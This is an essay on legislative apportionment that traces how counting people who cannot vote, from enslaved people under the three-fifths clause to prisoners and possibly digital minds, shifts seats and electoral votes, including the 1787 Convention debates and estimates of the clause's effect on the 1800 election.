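# Counting people who cannot vote: apportionment from the three-fifths clause to prisoners and digital minds

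## How counting people gives power to those who vote

Apportionment divides a fixed number of legislative seats among states or areas according to a count of people. The people counted are called the population base. In the United States, this base is much larger than the number of eligible voters. It includes children, foreign nationals and prisoners, and until the Civil War it included enslaved people at three-fifths of their number. Counting these people gives more seats to the place where the census records them, but only the voters there choose who fills those seats.

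Counting people who cannot vote is harmless, or even useful, for most of those counted. It becomes a problem with a controlled population, meaning people whom someone else holds or owns and who have no independent vote, because their controller (a person, firm or state) can gain political power from their presence. Enslaved Americans were a controlled population, and prisoners are one today. Digital minds, which would run on computers and might have morally important interests, could become another if a legislature ever counted them while companies or governments ran them.

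### From the census to a seat

Every ten years the U.S. Census Bureau counts everyone who usually lives in the country, regardless of age or citizenship, and it tells the public that people don't have to be eligible to vote to be counted. For apportionment, it adds soldiers and federal civilian staff stationed abroad, and dependents living with them, if it can assign them to a home state (U.S. Census Bureau, 2021). It leaves out the District of Columbia.

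The totals then determine how many of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives each state receives. Under the procedure described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About Congressional Apportionment*, each of the fifty states gets one seat. The other 385 go, one at a time, to whichever state has the highest priority value. For a state with population P and n seats, that value is P divided by the square root of n(n + 1). This gives P/√2, or about 0.71P, for a state's second seat and P/√6, or about 0.41P, for its third. A state's priority value falls with each seat it receives, which keeps seats roughly in line with population.

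The House has had 435 seats for more than a century, except for a short period when Alaska and Hawaii joined, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Perspective*. One state can therefore gain a seat only if another loses one. The 2020 count was 331,108,434 people, or about 761,000 per seat. It shifted seven seats among 13 states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Apportionment and Redistricting Process for the U.S. House of Representatives*.

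Presidential elections also depend on this count. In the Electoral College, which formally elects the president, each state gets one vote for each of its House seats and two more for its senators.

State officials then carry out redistricting, which means drawing the boundaries of U.S. House and state legislative districts. Each House district elects one member. All fifty states use the census count of total population to draw these districts, as the majority noted in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), which was about whether Texas had to give districts equal numbers of voters instead.

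Who is counted and who may vote are separate decisions. In Federalist 54, one of the essays written to win support for the Constitution, James Madison explained that seats would follow the number of inhabitants, while representatives would be chosen by "such part of the inhabitants, as the state itself may designate." Later amendments have greatly limited the states' freedom to decide who votes, but a group can still be included in one decision and not the other.

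### Bases, shares and the weight of a vote

A little notation makes the effect easy to measure. Let F be the free residents of a state, whether or not they vote, and C its controlled population. Let k be the fraction of the controlled population that goes into the count. The state's base is

B = F + kC

and its share of the seats is B divided by the sum of all the states' bases. With V voters in the state, the relative weight of each voter is B/V. Setting k at 1 gives a full count, setting it at 3/5 gives the three-fifths count, and setting it at 0 gives what might be called a no-fifths count.

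Two hypothetical states, X and Y, share 24 seats. Each has 300,000 free residents, of whom 100,000 vote. State Y also holds 200,000 people who cannot vote.

| Fraction counted (k) | Base of X | Base of Y | House seats, X and Y | Electoral votes, X and Y | Weight of a Y voter (X voter = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 12 and 12 | 14 and 14 | 1.00 |
| 3/5 | 300,000 | 420,000 | 10 and 14 | 12 and 16 | 1.40 |
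| 1 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 9 and 15 | 11 and 17 | 1.67 |

The two states have the same number of voters in every row. Under the full count, the half of the voters who live outside State X choose 15 of the 24 seats. State X has three fewer seats than under the no-fifths count, even though its population is the same, because the total number of seats is fixed. The three-fifths count gives the other state one seat fewer than the full count and two more than the no-fifths count, and people have argued from both comparisons since 1787.

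The weight B/V can also rise in ways the table leaves out. If State Y takes the vote away from half of its 100,000 voters, its base stays the same, so it keeps all its seats and each remaining voter has twice the weight. The weight also rises if the state brings in more people to hold captive, because the base grows while the number of voters stays the same. Opponents of the Constitution saw this at once. In *Not “Three-Fifths of a Person”* (Commonplace, 2024), the historian Nathaniel Green quotes a New York writer with the pen name Brutus, who complained that slave states would receive extra members for every cargo of captives they imported.

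Actual representation strays from B/V, sometimes by a lot, because seats come in whole numbers and every state gets at least one. After the 2010 census, Wyoming had one representative for fewer than 570,000 people while Montana had one for nearly a million, a contrast that Justice Samuel Alito drew in a separate opinion in the Texas case. The extra weight goes equally to all the voters of a state. A farmer in State Y who holds no slaves gains as much as the largest slaveholder, so the slaveholder's benefit depends on how the neighbors vote.

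Inside a state the arithmetic runs a little differently. Redistricting makes the bases of the districts nearly equal, so a vote weighs more where there are fewer voters. The legal scholar Robert Bennett has a simple example, which the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, reprinted in an article against the *Evenwel* ruling. Two districts have 50,000 people each. One has 20,000 eligible voters and the other 40,000, so a voter in the first has twice the influence of a voter in the second. A prison can produce such a gap all by itself. In Concord, New Hampshire, prisoners make up about 31 percent of one city ward, and Emery and Royer, in *Prison Gerrymandering in the Context of One Person, One Vote* (2025), work out that a vote there is worth about 45 percent more than one elsewhere in the city. (They divide by all free residents, so the figure holds for voters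 only if the wards have similar shares of children and other non-voters.)

### When can one person's vote stand in for another's?

Counting a baby has the same effect as counting an enslaved adult, because each adds to the apportionment base without adding to the number of voters. Any moral difference between the two cases has to come from what the voters are likely to do with their extra weight. The traditional defense of counting non-voters is virtual representation, the claim that people without a vote are still represented by others who vote. An opponent of this claim gave one of the clearest accounts of when it is true.

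In 1765 the British Parliament imposed a tax on its American colonies through the Stamp Act. Defenders of the tax admitted that the colonists elected nobody to Parliament, but said that Parliament represented them anyway, just as it represented the merchants of London and the inhabitants of Leeds, Manchester and Birmingham, who elected nobody either. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, replied in *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies* (1765) that the two situations were nothing alike. A Manchester man without a vote could acquire one. Many people like him already had one, and some sat in Parliament. Above all, a law that hurt him would hurt them too: "The one can't be injured, and the other indemnified."

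None of this held for an American. Parliament could tax the colonies without a single English voter feeling it. Dulany added that laws ruinous to the colonies might even become popular in England, because English voters would expect the burden on the Americans to lighten their own. Virtual representation can therefore fail in two ways. Voters may not notice what happens to the people they supposedly represent, in which case giving those voters extra weight does the non-voters little good. Or they may profit from it, in which case the extra weight does the non-voters harm.

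Edmund Burke, the Irish-born member of Parliament, had a higher opinion of virtual representation, though he defined it strictly. In a 1792 letter quoted in *The Avatars of Virtual Representation* (Pârvu, 2010), he required "a communion of interests, and a sympathy in feelings and desires" between those who act and those in whose name they act. Where that exists, Burke held, virtual representation may serve people better than an election, since voters sometimes choose badly and a common interest seldom misleads. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin reads Burke as meaning broad, mostly economic interests that whole towns share, so that a member for one port could speak for another. Pârvu adds that Burke never separated virtual representation entirely from elections, because someone with the same interests had to be electing a representative. Burke was writing in favor of votes for Irish Catholics,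 whom the law then excluded, and he complained in the letter that candidates had no reason to love, respect or fear them.

### Children, foreign residents and people in custody

Children meet Dulany's test about as well as any group without a vote can. Parents vote in every district, and a bad school hurts them as well as their children. The majority in *Evenwel* also used schools as an example of non-voters' stake in politics. Voters' and children's interests can still conflict, since a seventy-year-old may gain from a pension that today's children will have to fund. But children grow into voters, and no one has a lasting interest in preventing that. In the 1866 debates on the Fourteenth Amendment, members of Congress made the same argument for wives. Senator Luke Poland said that fathers, husbands and brothers would guard the interests of the women and children in their families as carefully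 as their own. The argument now looks much weaker for wives, since many women did not think their husbands' votes protected them, and women won the vote nationally in 1920.

Resident noncitizens are a harder case. They use the same roads and hospitals as voters, and the *Evenwel* majority pointed out that representatives help all residents who have trouble getting public benefits. But voters may want the opposite of what noncitizens want on immigration law, and there is no family tie to soften the conflict. In 1866 the usual answer was that noncitizens would soon be able to vote. At least 22 states or territories let some foreigners vote before naturalization at some point in that era, and Congress generally assumed that most would wait no more than five years. The article that the Federalist Society published argues that this answer no longer holds, because many noncitizens now remain without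 a vote from one census to the next. It concludes that their position most resembles that of freed slaves whom Southern states kept from voting.

The article is right about the wait, but the comparison goes too far. Nobody owns noncitizens, and they can usually quit a job, keep their wages and move to another state. Their neighbors gain some voting weight from their presence and would lose some of it if they became voters, but the neighbors have no power to keep them there. Immigrants in detention are an exception, since they are not free to leave. Whether states should count all residents or only eligible voters is a separate dispute that does not depend on ownership.

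The theory fails completely for enslaved people. Counting them gave more weight to voters who included their owners, and the laws that helped owners most, such as one for the return of runaways, did the most harm to the enslaved. Alito's opinion cites the historian George Van Cleve, who writes that the slave states saw representation for slaves as political protection for their wealth in slaves. It also quotes the legal scholar Akhil Amar, who says of a master's power to maim and sell enslaved people, "If this could count as virtual representation, anything could," and notes that masters did not as a rule even claim to represent the best interests of the people they held.

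A higher k can harm the people being counted, even though it sounds like more recognition. For a child it probably does bring a little more public money and attention to the place where the child lives, but for an enslaved person it meant more seats for the defenders of slavery. Of the three counts in the table, zero served the enslaved best. The slaveholding states understood the arithmetic and wanted the highest count they could get.

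After emancipation, some Northern Democrats argued that elected members also represented people who could not vote, a claim slaveholders had not bothered to make. Representative Philip Johnson told the House that a faithful member speaks for everyone in the district, black and white, and that voters were unlikely to betray those who could not vote. Senator John Sherman disagreed, arguing that if some people were unfit to vote, their neighbors should not vote on their behalf.

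Prisoners stand between foreign residents and the enslaved. The voters near a prison do not own the inmates, and most inmates will one day leave. But inmates cannot move away and usually cannot vote, and local people may believe, often wrongly, that their town's economy depends on keeping the cells full. Emery and Royer describe an Iowa city councilman who won with two write-in votes in a ward made up almost entirely of prisoners. When a reporter asked whether he thought of the inmates as his constituents, he answered, "They don't vote, so, I guess, not really." They also cite the political scientist Rebecca Thorpe, who found that rural legislators with prisons in their districts backed harsher criminal justice policies than both rural legislators without prisons and other members of their own party. That fits Dulany's worse case, in which voters profit from the harm. Thorpe's finding is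 evidence of a conflict of interest, but it does not show that the count causes it, because a legislator who wants to protect prison jobs would have the same motive if the census counted every inmate somewhere else.

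## How the three-fifths ratio was agreed in 1787

American politicians first used the three-fifths ratio to divide shared expenses among the states. With only money at stake, the slaveholding states argued for a low count of enslaved people, since each person counted would raise what they owed.

Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress could not tax anyone and had to ask each of the thirteen states to help pay for the Revolutionary War and other common expenses. The 1776 draft of the Articles set each state's share by its number of inhabitants, including enslaved people. Thomas Jefferson's notes on the debate, which the University of Chicago Press reprints in *Article 1, Section 2, Clause 3*, record the main positions. Samuel Chase of Maryland objected that slaves were property and no more members of the state than cattle. John Adams replied that laborers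 produce the surplus that pays taxes, whatever one calls them, so 500 slaves should count the same as 500 freemen. Benjamin Harrison of Virginia proposed counting two slaves as one freeman. Congress rejected Chase's plan to count only white inhabitants, but the final Articles avoided the question of how to count slaves by basing each state's share on land values.

In 1783 Congress tried to go back to sharing expenses among the states by population. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Amendment to Share Expenses According to Population* (2024), a committee proposed three-fifths on March 18, the fraction disappeared two days later, and a new committee proposed one-half on March 28. In that day's debate, printed in *Elliot's Debates, Volume 5*, several New Englanders wanted four slaves to count as three freemen. John Rutledge of South Carolina would accept two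 slaves for one freeman but thought three for one fairer, and a Maryland delegate wanted four for one. Madison then offered five for three. Congress accepted his ratio, struck out the whole clause the same day, and put it back on April 1.

Both sides guessed at how much taxable wealth an enslaved worker produced, and nobody measured it. Those who wanted a high count said that slaves produced less than free workers but also cost less to feed and clothe. Their opponents answered that slaves had no interest in their work and did as little as they could. The amendment needed the consent of all thirteen states and got eleven, so it never took effect, but the delegates who met in Philadelphia four years later all knew the three-fifths ratio.

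### From tax bill to seats

Each state had one vote in the old Congress, so a larger population count gave it no more power. When the Constitutional Convention of 1787 planned a House of Representatives with seats in proportion to population, the slave states and the New Englanders switched positions on how to count enslaved people. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts said that the slave states had once called Black people inferior to freemen and now insisted that they were equal. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina replied that the New Englanders had reversed their position too.

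Each state delegation cast one vote. The main votes on the count went as follows.

| Date in 1787 | Proposal | States for and against |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Three-fifths count for the House | 9 to 2 |
| July 11 | Full count | 3 to 7 |
| July 11 | Three-fifths count | 4 to 6 |
| July 12 | Full count | 2 to 8 |
| July 12 | Three-fifths count for seats and direct taxes together | 6 to 2, two divided |
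| August 8 | Free inhabitants only | 1 to 10 |
| September 13 | Take direct taxes out of the clause | 3 to 8 |

Teaching American History's *Debates in the Constitutional Convention* collects the delegates' exchanges. On June 11 Roger Sherman of Connecticut proposed counting only free inhabitants. Rutledge and Pierce Butler, both of South Carolina, wanted representation to follow the money each state contributed, because, as Butler put it, money was power. James Wilson of Pennsylvania, seconded by Charles Pinckney of South Carolina, then proposed the 1783 formula and pointed out that eleven states had already agreed to it as a tax rule. The ratio passed easily, although Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts asked why slaves, who were property in the South, should count toward representation any more than the cattle and horses of the North.

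A month later the agreement broke down. Madison's notes for *Wednesday, July 11* show Butler and General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney, Charles Pinckney's cousin, asking for slaves to be counted in full. Butler said that a slave's labor in South Carolina was worth as much as a freeman's in Massachusetts, and that the main purpose of government was to protect property. George Mason of Virginia admitted that a full count would favor his own state but opposed it as unjust. He thought slaves should count for something, since they raised the value of land, increased trade and might serve as soldiers in an emergency, but he could not regard them as equal to freemen. In Madison's record of these July debates, nobody who wanted a full count argued that enslaved people had interests of their own that a congressman should represent.

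Wilson, who had introduced the three-fifths ratio, now said that he could not see what principle it rested on. He asked why slaves, if they were counted as citizens, were not counted equally with white citizens, and why, if they were counted as property, other property was left out. He answered neither question and defended the ratio only by saying that the need for compromise had to override both objections. He also worried that mixing Black and white people in one count would disgust Pennsylvanians.

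Gouverneur Morris, also of Pennsylvania, opposed the three-fifths count. He said he had to do injustice either to the southern states or to human nature, and that he would do it to the southern states. The delegates voted the count down that afternoon, with South Carolina among the states against it, presumably because it wanted a higher ratio. The next day William Davie of North Carolina announced that his state would never join on any terms that rated slaves below three-fifths. Morris answered that Pennsylvania would never agree to a representation of slaves at all. The delegates broke this deadlock with a rule about taxes, and on July 13 they settled on counting people and struck "wealth" from the formula. Morris objected that the fraction no longer made sense. If slaves were counted as inhabitants, he said, they ought to count in full, and if they were counted as property, then "wealth"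 had been the right word. Butler said more bluntly that the southern states wanted security that nobody would take their slaves away.

### Morris's speech of August 8

Morris tried again in August, moving to insert "free" before "inhabitants." He restated Wilson's dilemma as a demand: "Are they men? Then make them citizens and let them vote." If they were property, he asked, why did the houses of Philadelphia not count, when they were worth more than all the slaves in the rice swamps of South Carolina? Under the clause, he said, a Georgian who went to Africa and kidnapped people into bondage would have more votes than a Pennsylvanian horrified by the practice. He predicted that the southern states would import more slaves because each one would add to their votes. Luther Martin of Maryland made the same point two weeks later, in a speech excerpted in Minnesota State's *Debates on Slavery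 (1787)*.

In the rest of the speech, Morris described the burdens on the North. Northerners would have to march south to put down slave revolts, and they would pay most of the import duties, because the tax on a free laborer's tea was more than the tax on everything a slave consumed. Morris said he would sooner pay a tax to buy every slave in the country than leave posterity with such a constitution.

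Sherman replied that the arrangement was less objectionable than it looked. He said that it represented the free men of the South in proportion to the taxes they paid, and that slaves were counted only in estimating those taxes. Only New Jersey voted for Morris's amendment, and his own state, Pennsylvania, voted against it. Morris had not argued only on moral grounds. In July he had also objected that Pennsylvanians would revolt at being put "on a footing with slaves."

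### What the wording meant

The final clause apportions "Representatives and direct Taxes" among the states by adding "three fifths of all other Persons," meaning enslaved people, to the number of free persons. It counts indentured servants as free and excludes "Indians not taxed." The fraction was used to calculate each state's total, and enslaved people had no vote.

The common phrase "three-fifths of a person" misdescribes the clause. Nathaniel Green, in his Commonplace article, found nobody who used it in 1787 or 1788. People then spoke of a ratio of five slaves to three freemen, and even that offended some. One delegate to the Massachusetts ratifying convention asked whether five "smart negro slaves" were to equal three of "our children." The fraction did not measure race either. Some July drafts would have counted only white people in full and everyone else at three-fifths, but the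 final text counted free Black residents as whole persons. The convention voted on August 20 to remove the words "white and other" from the counting rule, according to the Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention*.

The word "Persons" in the three-fifths clause gave enslaved people no rights. Green argues that the clause gave slaveholders a reason to insist on the humanity of the people they owned, since only persons could add to the count. The clause does not use the word "slave", and in September the delegates changed "servitude" to "service" in the phrase about indentured servants, because "servitude" seemed to describe slaves and "service" the obligations of free people.

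### How direct taxes came into the bargain

Madison's notes for *Thursday, July 12* show how the delegates linked representation to taxation in a single day. Morris first moved that taxation be proportional to representation, so that a state that demanded seats for its slaves would also have to pay taxes for them.

Mason liked the principle but saw a practical difficulty, and Morris partly agreed. Congress cannot divide a tariff among the states in advance, because it collects the money at the ports from whoever imports the goods. Morris therefore limited the rule to direct taxes, roughly those on heads or land rather than on trade and consumption, and the amended motion passed without opposition. The Convention never defined "direct taxes", and nobody answered when Rufus King of Massachusetts asked in August for the term's precise meaning.

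After Davie's ultimatum, Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut proposed three-fifths as the rule for direct taxes, and Edmund Randolph of Virginia asked for an explicit guarantee that the same ratio would apply to seats. Wilson then suggested reversing the order of the sentence, so that slaves were counted in the rule for taxes and representation followed taxes. He argued that the result would be the same but would cause less offense. The delegates accepted his wording along with a census every ten years.

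Under the rule, Congress would set the total amount of a direct tax and charge each state according to its share of the count. A state with a tenth of the count would have about a tenth of the House and owe a tenth of the tax.

Morris soon wanted to drop the tax half. The Heritage Foundation's *The Three-Fifths Clause*, an essay by the law professor Rebecca Zietlow, quotes his explanation that he had meant it only "as a bridge to assist us over a certain gulph." Zietlow also quotes Madison's note that the purpose was to make one side less eager for representation for slaves and the other less hostile to it. The essay says that Morris's proviso did not succeed, but Madison's notes show that it passed once it was limited to direct taxes. The tax wording stayed in the clause. Madison's notes for *Thursday, September 13* record that John Dickinson of Delaware and Wilson tried to remove "and direct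 taxes" as out of place in a clause about the House. Morris replied that the words were there "to exclude the appearance of counting the negroes in the representation."

### Madison's defense in Federalist 54

Madison had to give the public a better justification for the bargain. In *The Federalist 54*, he wrote as Publius, the pen name he shared with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay, and gave most of the argument to an imaginary southerner. The southerner says that the law treats slaves partly as property, because a master can sell them and profit from their work, and partly as persons, because it protects their lives and punishes their crimes. He argues that a fraction suits this mixed status, and that it would be unfair to count slaves when dividing taxes among the states but ignore them when dividing seats.

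Madison then raises the good objection that the slave states did not count slaves when they apportioned their own legislatures, so the Union should not count them either. The southerner answers that seats are allotted by number of inhabitants, whether or not they can vote, so slaves should count in full and the South is being moderate in accepting less.

Madison also argued that a rich state needs extra seats to protect its property because it cannot influence other states the way a rich man influences how his neighbors vote. This argument comes closest to what Butler had said in the Convention. But it leaves Wilson's question unanswered, because the clause gives no extra seats for ships, shops or Philadelphia houses. The argument from mixed status is weak for a different reason, which is that slave-state law created that status, so Madison was letting the slaveholders' own laws determine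 how many seats their states would get. He conceded in the essay that the reasoning might be "a little strained in some points."

In the last paragraph of the essay, Madison makes a separate argument in his own voice. If the census decided only seats, states would want to overstate their populations, and if it decided only taxes, they would want to understate them. Using one count for both would give each state "opposite interests" that would balance each other and keep the census accurate.

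### Did the opposite interests balance?

Suppose Congress uses the same count to divide H seats and a yearly direct tax of T dollars among the states, and each seat is worth v dollars a year to a state's voters. A state that raises its share of the count by a small amount d gains representation worth dHv dollars a year and pays dT dollars more in tax. The gain and the added tax cancel only when T is about equal to Hv.

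Congress levied apportioned direct taxes only four times before 1861: $2 million in 1798, during a naval conflict with France, then $3 million in 1813, $6 million in 1815 and $3 million in 1816, because of the War of 1812. Tariffs funded most federal spending.

The three-fifths count gives the hypothetical State Y two extra seats in every session of Congress, but it also raises the state's share of any direct tax from 50 percent to about 58 percent. If States X and Y had paid all four direct taxes by themselves, State Y would have paid about $1.17 million more of the $14 million total than if enslaved people had not been counted. That is less than $4 for each free resident, spread over seven decades, and it overstates the burden because the real taxes fell on a country with several times as many people.

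The delegates could foresee this. On July 11, the day before the tax bargain, Madison said everyone seemed to expect federal revenue to come mainly from taxes on imports and exports. The finished Constitution banned taxes on exports, which protected the crops that slaves grew. Gerry complained on July 12 that the tax principle could not be carried out, and Morris said in August that it was idle to think the government could tax people directly across so large a country. Even in June 1788, while defending the power to levy direct taxes before the Virginia ratifying convention, Madison said the government would raise money in the easiest way (University of Chicago Press, *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 1*).

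This probably harmed the census less than it harmed the balance of power. Randolph had already argued that the federal government should run the count because the states had too much at stake to be impartial, and federal marshals took the census from 1790. Slaveholding states could gain seats even with an accurate census, and dishonest counting was never their main way of gaining them.

The tax link did help win votes for ratification in 1788, even though Congress might never levy the tax. King had called the counting of slaves a "most grating circumstance" in August 1787, but in January he told the Massachusetts convention that representation and taxation should go hand in hand and that the ratio was "the language of all America," according to the debates reprinted by the University of Chicago Press. Some Southerners took the tax threat seriously. Green quotes William Goudy of North Carolina,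 who did not want to "be represented with negroes," especially if it increased his burdens.

### A favor to slaveholders or a limit on them?

Those who call the clause proslavery compare it with counting no slaves at all. Enslaved people had added nothing to a state's vote under the Articles, and now they added seats in the House and electoral votes for president. Green quotes southern supporters of the Constitution who told their own voters that the count was highly favorable to the South. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison and his followers saw the clause as part of a larger bargain, which Finkelman (2008) describes in *Making a Covenant with Death*. In their view, the South lacked the people and weapons to hunt fugitives and suppress revolts, and the Constitution obliged the North to help. They thought ordinary political give-and-take was enough to produce this bargain, without a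 conspiracy of evil men.

Those who call the three-fifths ratio a limit compare it with the full count of slaves that South Carolina and Georgia demanded and twice failed to get. Marquette University Law School's *What Difference Did the Constitution’s Three-Fifths Clause Really Make?* adds that white women, children, free Black people and white men without property all counted in full, although most of them could not vote. Compared with that rule, the ratio reduced the slave states' count. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, went further in an 1860 speech in Glasgow, arguing that the clause rewarded freedom because a state that freed its slaves would add the missing two-fifths to its count.

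Douglass's arithmetic is correct if the freed people stay in the state. But the three counts gave states different incentives to acquire or free enslaved people. Under the full count that the South demanded, a state would add one person to its apportionment base by acquiring an enslaved person and nothing by freeing one. Under the three-fifths count, it would add 0.6 by acquiring one and 0.4 by freeing one. Under Morris's amendment, which left enslaved people out of the count, it would add nothing by acquiring one and a whole person by freeing one. On both points, the compromise was better than the southern demand and worse than Morris's amendment.

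The comparison with women and children is weaker, because nobody could buy more of them at a market, and husbands and fathers did not generally hold them for sale. So the reading of the clause as a limit depends mostly on whether the Convention could have agreed to leave enslaved people out of the count. Davie said that North Carolina would walk out over that, and the Teaching American History collection's editor accepts that there would have been no union without concessions to slavery. Morris was ready to let the southern states go, but the other delegates never tested the threat. If it was real, the alternative to the clause was a separate southern country. Whether that would have been better for the enslaved depends on whether Garrison was right that slavery could not have survived without northern help.

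## How many seats and presidential votes the three-fifths clause moved

The three-fifths clause gave the slave states more House seats than they would have had if no enslaved people were counted, and fewer than if all were counted, as Law & Liberty's *What Did the Three-Fifths Clause Really Mean?* points out. Every estimate of the clause's effect therefore depends on which of these two counts it uses as the baseline.

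Estimates also differ in how they treat the size of the House. Early Congresses set that size by choosing a ratio of representation, such as one seat for every 33,000 people, then dividing each state's count by it and dropping the remainder. If a historian removes enslaved people from the count and keeps the same ratio, the House shrinks. Keeping the House at its actual size requires a ratio with fewer people per seat, which redistributes the lost seats among all the states, including the southern ones. This makes the estimate of the South's gain from the clause considerably smaller.

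### Seats in the House

The first House based on a census met in 1793 with 105 members. The table shows how many of them came from Maryland, Virginia, Kentucky, the Carolinas and Georgia, and how many would have come from those states under the other two counts. It leaves out Delaware, a slave state that gets one seat under all three counts.

| Count of enslaved people | Ratio stays at 1:33,000 | House stays at 105 |
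|---|---|---|
| No-fifths | 33 of 90 | 39 of 105 |
| Three-fifths (actual) | 47 of 105 | 47 of 105 |
| Full | 53 of 111 | 52 of 105 |

The most often quoted figures, 47 seats with the clause and 33 without it, come from the historian Leonard Richards, and Garry Wills repeats them in The New York Review of Books (2003). They agree with the independent scholar Michael Rosin's state-by-state figures in *The Three-Fifths Rule and the Presidential Elections of 1800 and 1824* (2018). The full-count figure of 53 adds six seats to the 47. *The Impact of the Three-fifths Clause on Representation*, from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, calculates these as three for Virginia and one each for Maryland, North Carolina and South Carolina. The right-hand column applies the same divide-and-round-down method to the same census, with one seat per 28,500 people or so for the no-fifths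 count and about one per 34,500 for the full count.

The clause was worth 14 seats to the South by one method and 8 by the other. The smaller number is the better guide to power, because power in a legislature depends on the share of the votes. Without the clause, the South would have had about 37 percent of the seats by either method (33 of 90 or 39 of 105), compared with the 45 percent it actually had. In a House of 105, the other states would have had eight more members, a loss that the 14-seat figure almost entirely leaves out.

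The clause applied in the North too. New York had 340,120 people in 1790, of whom 21,324 were enslaved. Counting three-fifths of the enslaved gave the state an apportionment population of 331,591, just over the 330,000 needed for ten seats. Its free population alone was 318,796, enough for nine. If the fraction had been one-half, as a committee proposed in 1783, New York would have counted 329,458 people and fallen 542 short of the tenth seat.

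The numbers are less certain for the First Congress, which met before any census. The historian Patrick Rael, in *A Compact for the Good of America?*, counts 30 of the 65 seats as southern and estimates that the southern states would have had 18 without the clause. But the Convention reached 65 by bargaining in committees. Rosin calculates that simple division of the delegates' population estimates would have given the same six states (including Delaware) 24 of 56 seats under the three-fifths rule and 18 of 53 if enslaved people were not counted. About half of Rael's twelve seats therefore seem to have come from negotiation rather than the three-fifths clause.

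For later decades, Wills quotes Richards's figures of 76 southern seats instead of 59 in 1812, and 98 instead of 73 in 1833. Richards says the slave states always had a third more seats than their free population warranted. By his figures, the excess was 42 percent in 1793, 29 percent in 1812 and 34 percent in 1833. The lower figures for 1812 and 1833 presumably assume a smaller House, as the one for 1793 does, so these comparisons also overstate how many seats changed hands.

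After the 1820 census, Congress set the ratio at one seat per 40,000 people counted, which produced a House of 213. Rosin finds that without enslaved people in the count, the same ratio would have produced 191 seats, and a House of 213 would have needed a ratio of 1:36,000. Virginia had 22 seats and would have had 16 or 17. New York had 34 seats and would still have had 34 at 1:40,000. Its loss appears only when the House is held at 213 seats, in which case it would have had 37.

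The South also lost seats compared with a full count of enslaved people, though writers disagree about how many. In his Marquette University Law School article, the legal historian Gordon Hylton estimates that a full count would have narrowed the North's lead in the 1820s from 123–89 to about 113–99, a shift of ten seats. He puts the South's loss after 1850 at only two or three seats. Rael quotes a Louisiana congressman, John Landrum, who complained during the secession crisis that a full count would have given his side sixteen more members.

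Landrum's figure is more believable than Hylton's if the House is allowed to grow. Hylton says the clause took about 1.5 million people out of the South's count. The country had about 23 million people and 234 representatives, so 1.5 million people would account for about fifteen seats. In a House of fixed size, the South would lose fewer seats, but still well over three. Hylton seems to have reached the low figure by comparing the South's share of the population, 39 percent, with its share of the seats, 38 percent, and rounding can hide several seats in that comparison.

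Hylton argues more broadly that even a full count would never have given the South control of the House. That holds on most ways of counting, but the margin was narrow in 1793. In a House of 105, a full count would have given the six southern states 52 members, one short of a majority, and adding Delaware's single member would have given them 53.

### Did Jefferson owe the clause his presidency?

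Because each state gets one electoral vote for every House seat it holds, the clause also moved votes for president. In 1800 Thomas Jefferson beat the sitting president, John Adams, by 73 electoral votes to 65. New England Federalists, who supported Adams, said at once that counting enslaved people had given Jefferson his margin. Wills quotes a Boston newspaper that described Jefferson riding into the temple of liberty "on the shoulders of slaves," and traces the phrase "Negro President" to the Federalist Timothy Pickering.

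Many modern historians agree with the Federalists. Their usual source is William Freehling, who calculated in 1990 that the clause gave the South 14 extra electors, that 12 of them voted for Jefferson, and that without them Adams would have won by 63 to 61. Rael's claim that Jefferson owed the margin to five extra votes from Virginia cannot be right as it stands, because without those five votes Jefferson would still have won by 68 to 65. Changing the result also requires removing the extra votes of other southern states.

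Rosin first corrects Freehling's count using Freehling's own method. New York voted for Jefferson, so its tenth seat must also be removed, which makes the result 63 to 60. Maryland and North Carolina chose electors by district, and each would have had two fewer electors. Rosin takes the maps the two states actually used to elect eight and ten congressmen and adds up the 1800 county votes within each district. In Maryland, Jefferson gets five electors and Adams three, instead of splitting ten evenly. In North Carolina, Jefferson's 8 to 4 lead becomes a 5–5 tie. With these changes, Adams wins 64 to 59.

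The Maryland result shows why we can't simply subtract "slave votes" from a candidate's total. Jefferson won as many electors there with eight districts as with ten. With nine districts, according to Rosin, he would have won six, gaining an elector even though the state lost one.

Rosin's more serious objection is that Freehling's calculation assumes a Congress without the three-fifths clause would still have chosen a ratio of 1:33,000. The real Congress settled on that ratio after months of fighting over remainders, the people left over when each state's count was divided. The remainders totaled nearly 230,000 people at 1:30,000 (not counting South Carolina, whose census returns were late) and about 143,000 at 1:33,000. Before accepting 1:33,000, Congress passed a bill that gave eight extra seats to the states with the largest remainders, six of them in the North, but George Washington vetoed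 it on Jefferson's advice.

If only free people had been counted, the remainders would have been different, and 1:33,000 would have lost most of its appeal. The Constitution's limit might also have been different. It allows no more than one representative for every 30,000 people, which the Convention lowered from 40,000 on its last day. Rosin argues that delegates working with smaller state populations would have started from about 35,000 and ended between 25,000 and 30,000. The Second Congress would then have used that limit or something close to it. These are the results for each ratio.

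| Ratio of representation | Total electoral votes | Result in 1800 without the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1:25,000 | 154 | Adams in 98.93% of cases, a tie in 1.05%, Jefferson in 0.02% |
| 1:26,000 | 150 | Adams in 98.93% of cases, a tie in 1.05%, Jefferson in 0.02% |
| 1:27,000 | 143 | Adams, 73–70 |
| 1:28,000 | 141 | Jefferson, 71–70 |
| 1:29,000 | 134 | A tie, 67–67 |
| 1:30,000 | 131 | Adams in 75.74% of cases, Jefferson in 24.26% |

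The percentages come from North Carolina. At three of the ratios the state would have had eleven or thirteen electors, and it never drew a map with that many districts. Rosin had a computer draw about 50,000 maps for each number of districts, keeping counties whole and district populations within 20 percent of the average, and counted how often each candidate would have won. These percentages are not the real odds of each outcome, because a real legislature draws a map with some idea of whom it will help.

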